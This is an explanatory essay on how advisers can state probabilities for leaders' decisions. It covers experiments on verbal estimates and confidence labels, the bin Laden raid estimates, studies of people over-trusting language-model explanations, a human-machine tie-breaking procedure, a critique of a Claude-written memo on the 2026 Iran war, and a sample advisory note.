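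Bonnie Wintle and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 with Directive 203's scale and 924 people. Readers who saw only the words interpreted them in line with the directive 32% of the time. Adding the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised that to 66%. Putting the scale in a table that readers could click to open made little difference. The bracketed range adds only a few characters and greatly improved agreement, though about a third of interpretations were still wrong.

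In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read estimates in words, and more interested in gathering further information. This is evidence against the common worry that numbers may make leaders reckless by looking more scientific than they are. But having to give numbers made the people producing the estimates more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate to begin with. Numbers therefore seem to help the reader more than the analyst, which is another reason to check an analyst's past forecasts.

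### Probability and confidence

Intelligence reports often add that analysts have "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence in a judgment. These ratings are supposed to describe the quality of the evidence rather than the chance of the event. For example, the probability that a coin lands heads is only 50%, but anyone can be highly confident in that figure.

In practice readers confuse confidence with probability. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence, but this hasn't ended the confusion, according to a paper written in about 2019 and released in 2024 (National Intelligence University, 2024). The agencies had never agreed on what should count towards confidence. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but only some considered the number of assumptions or the potential for deception. Most reports seemed to give confidence as "moderate". The paper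 includes an example of a combination that makes no sense, in which analysts judge with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow.

Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest replacing the confidence level with a statement of how much the estimate could still change, which they call its responsiveness. Their example is the search for Osama bin Laden.

In the spring of 2011 American officials had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might have been living. The leader of the CIA team looking for him put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, and most others said about 80%. A "red team", whose job was to challenge the evidence, estimated 40% or, in some accounts, 30%. President Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and treated the odds as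 50/50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that, for someone deciding what to do now, a set of estimates always amounts to their average, weighted by credibility. Equal weights on 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% give 69%. Obama's 50% implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest estimates, although the red team had been told to be skeptical and deserved less weight. *The Point Of Probabilities* argues instead that Obama meant only that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and wasn't estimating a probability. That may be what he meant, but he still needed some idea of the odds, since he would presumably not have sent helicopters into Pakistan on a 5% chance.

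Averaging estimates works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by estimating a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts would go higher than either. If the two facts are independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives 84%. An official who averages the reports of two agencies that don't share their sources could badly underestimate the danger.

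Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate why responsiveness matters with three situations in which the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70% today but could change by different amounts within a month. The last column of the table adds the value of that month, assuming a loss of 10 for either raiding the wrong compound or failing to raid the right one.

| What analysts might think in a month | Reduction in expected loss from waiting |
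|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely | 0 |
| 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0% (5%) | 0.5 |
| Still 70% (a 50% chance), 100% (35%) or 0% (15%) | 1.5 |

If bin Laden had a 10% chance of slipping away during the month, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.7, so waiting would be worthwhile only in the last situation. The phrase "moderate confidence" would describe all three situations equally well.

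The future estimates in each row average 70%, as they must. An adviser who expects the estimate to rise should already have raised it.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people can use such distinctions. Their *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* distinguishes between the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. National security professionals responded differently to each when judging high-stakes decisions.

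Bin Laden was in the compound, but one outcome can't show that the 95% estimate was better calibrated than the 60% one. His location was also easier to establish than a leader's intention, because he was either there or not, and a good enough source could have settled it. No source can reveal the intention of a leader who hasn't decided yet, so the adviser should say that part of the uncertainty will remain however long the client waits.

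### How people use a machine's advice

People who get advice from a machine also have to decide how far to trust it, and they tend to rely on the wrong signs. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and they trusted longer explanations more even though the answers were no more accurate. They judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities.

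Giving reasons has a similar drawback. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained contradictions. An adviser who wants a client to notice mistakes should therefore give sources the client can check rather than a longer argument.

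None of these experiments used a leader's voice. Like an explanation, a virtual president's reply is persuasive because it is fluent and detailed, but it gives no probability or source. It is safest to assume that people will trust it too much.

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a 2024 workshop in which experts were given an imaginary AI assistant during a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked before they would trust its options, which used up time. One compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because junior people might not dare to contradict it. This was a discussion rather than an experiment, but it suggests that officials should learn a system's record before a crisis.

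Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people forecast more accurately with a language model's assistance, even when the researchers had designed the assistant to be overconfident. But a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together were usually less accurate than the better of the two alone.

### Combining people and a machine

One way to limit overreliance is to have the person decide before seeing the machine's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple procedure in which a person and a machine each answer yes or no independently. If they agree, their answer is the decision; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

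If each person is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right in these cases:

| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| First person and machine | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 |
| First and second person, but not the machine | 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.1225 |
| Machine and second person, but not the first | 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.1575 |
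| Total | 0.805 |

The procedure is right 80.5% of the time, more often than the machine or a majority vote of three people, which would be right 78.4% of the time. It needs an average of 1.4 people per decision, compared with 2.4 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

The results were less impressive on real data because real errors aren't independent. Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting, where it beat the three-person majority by 10.4 and 4.5 percentage points. But the machine alone was more accurate than the procedure on all six. The people in the forecasting data were members of the public, many recruited online, rather than analysts or superforecasters.

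These results suggest that using the machine alone gives the most accurate answer to an ordinary question. There are two reasons to keep people involved in predictions about a leader. First, a diplomat who has spent hours with the leader may have information that no machine has, and combining predictions works best when each side has information the other lacks. Second, the procedure can guard against an irreversible mistake. If the government counts the machine's answer as a "yes" only above a very high probability, then below that level it will act only if both people independently say yes. The government will miss more real attacks this way, which is acceptable only if a needless strike is much worse than a missed warning.

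### A memo to the president, written afterwards

In March 2026, weeks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Alex de Waal, a scholar of conflict at Tufts University, tried to find out what an AI adviser would have told Trump. He describes the test in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* He told Claude to use only public material from 26 February or earlier. In about four minutes, it wrote a memo as the national security adviser on the possible outcomes of joining Israel in an attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader.

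The result, the World Peace Foundation's *Risks and Scenarios* (2026), is fluent and in several respects accurate. It warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, without waiting to see how the war went, and Iran did close it. Claude gave rapid political collapse in Iran a 10–15% chance, a prolonged regional war 40–50%, and a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners 35–45%. It labelled a deal with commanders of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, merely "speculative".

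These figures are hard to use. The three ranges add up to 85% at their lower ends and 110% at their upper ends, but the total can't exceed 100% if only one scenario can happen. The lower ends leave 15% for the deal and everything else, while the midpoints leave 2.5%. De Waal took "speculative" to mean near zero, but another reader could reasonably take it to mean one chance in ten.

The scenarios also overlap. In the prolonged war, the attack achieves neither regime change nor the destruction of the nuclear program. In the stalemate, the attack fails and the Islamic Republic survives. By October the war had lasted seven months and Khamenei's son was supreme leader, so both descriptions fitted and it was unclear which forecast to score. Separate questions would have been better: whether the government would fall within three months, whether fighting would continue after six, and whether oil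 traffic through the Strait would drop below half its normal level for a month. Each could have had its own probability, and the probabilities wouldn't have needed to add up to 100%.

The figure for rapid collapse is the most useful one, because a president who thought the war worthwhile only if Iran's government fell quickly could have compared 10–15% with the lowest chance he would accept. Reuters reported in *Before strikes, Trump was told attacking Iran is high risk, high reward* that Trump's actual briefers described the operation as high-risk and high-reward. If that is all they told him, he could not have made that comparison.

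But the memo isn't good evidence that Claude would have been right in advance, because de Waal wrote the prompt knowing what had happened. He specified that the attack would begin by killing the supreme leader. He asked for "scenarios, risks" and asked how Iran would retaliate, but didn't ask about benefits. An official on 26 February would have had several possible plans to ask about, and might have worded the question more optimistically.

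Some later information probably reached Claude as well. The memo cites a Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that Iran could disrupt the Strait for one to six months. Treene, Cohen and colleagues revealed that estimate for CNN in the third week of the war, citing four unnamed sources, in *US furiously seeks to avert potential monthslong closure of Strait of Hormuz*. De Waal checked that all of Claude's sources dated from 26 February or earlier, but Claude may have picked up the figure without citing its source. The memo also notes that Iran had been exporting oil at about three times the normal rate, but this detail is not suspect because Soon and Lee (2026) had reported it for Bloomberg on 25 February, in *Iran Ramps Up Oil Tanker Loading as US Builds Military Force*.

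The warning about the Strait was not new either. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that war games had repeatedly predicted the closure. Yet Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues report in *Trump administration underestimated Iran war’s impact on Strait of Hormuz* that the Pentagon and the National Security Council significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to close it. Officials may have been misled because Iran had backed down over the Strait before, when closing it would have put its leaders' survival at risk. Once the United States was trying to overthrow those leaders, they had much less to lose. A machine's memo repeating the unwelcome warning could have helped if someone had asked for it and read it.

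The dispute over how long the Strait would stay closed shows why a forecast needs to define its terms. In March the Pentagon's spokesman called a six-month closure "an impossibility". In late August, almost six months into the war, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that 6 to 7 million barrels of oil a day were getting out, roughly a third of the normal flow, and concluded that the Strait wasn't really closed. Whether the spokesman was right depends on what counts as closed, which nobody had defined beforehand.

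### A model advisory note

The note below is about the imaginary president from the earlier examples, who has now given a neighbor a deadline of 31 March. A satellite has found hidden ammunition stores. As before, the adviser would expect this in 60% of real preparations and 10% of bluffs, rising to 50% of bluffs if the president wants the satellite to find them. With a 25% chance that he does, the overall figure for bluffs is 20%, so the stores are three times as likely if he is preparing to attack as if he is bluffing. The last column gives the support for including each item.

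| Item | Entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the president order an attack across the border by 31 March? Militia raids do not count. | Forecasting practice |
| Base rate | 2% for all leaders' threats (20 of 1,000) and 25% for his own (3 of 12). Equal weight on both gives 13.5%. | Weak experimental evidence |
| Probability | 32%, or "unlikely (20–45%)" | Experiments |
| Range | 6% if he behaves like most leaders, 50% if he behaves as he has before | One experiment |
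| Main evidence and who controls it | Hidden ammunition, seen by our own satellite. Tanks on his state television, given no weight. | Experiments on citing sources |
| Case for deception | If he knows when the satellite passes, 16%. If he does not, 48%. | Argument and case histories |
| Track record | On similar questions, events given 25–40% happened 5 times out of 16. Only three questions concerned this president. | Argument |
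| What would change the estimate | A drone search this week has a 10% chance of finding blood supplies near the border, which would raise it to 77%. Otherwise it falls to 27%. | One experiment |
| No number given | Whether he has already made up his mind | Argument |

A government with the thresholds from the start of this section, 80% for striking and 20% for evacuating, should evacuate the border towns but not strike. It has no reason to wait for the drone search, because neither result would change either decision. It should use the time to examine the base rate, because if this president behaves like most leaders, the chance is 6% and even the evacuation is unnecessary.

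"Experiments" in the last column means that researchers have tested the item by itself, mostly on people reading about climate change or intelligence reports rather than on heads of government. The support for starting from a base rate is weak because, in the test of 37 instructions, it improved forecasts by an amount that could have been due to chance. Nobody has tested whether the whole note leads to better decisions than a single sentence with a number, and a busy president may read only the probability.

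The track record will often be the hardest entry to fill in. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prizewinning forecasting bots and found that even they struggled to tell how good their bots were. The builders tested changes piecemeal and often added complexity that didn't help. An adviser with no record on similar questions should write "none" rather than substitute a good score on elections and share prices.

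An adviser should also sometimes decline to give a probability, but less often than advisers would like. A client who isn't given one will still act on a guess, which will probably be worse than the adviser's. Lack of evidence about the leader is therefore not a good enough reason to decline, since the adviser can give the base rate and say that it describes leaders in general. A better reason is that the question has no checkable answer, as when a client asks whether a leader "really means it". The adviser should then propose a checkable question that specifies an action and a date.
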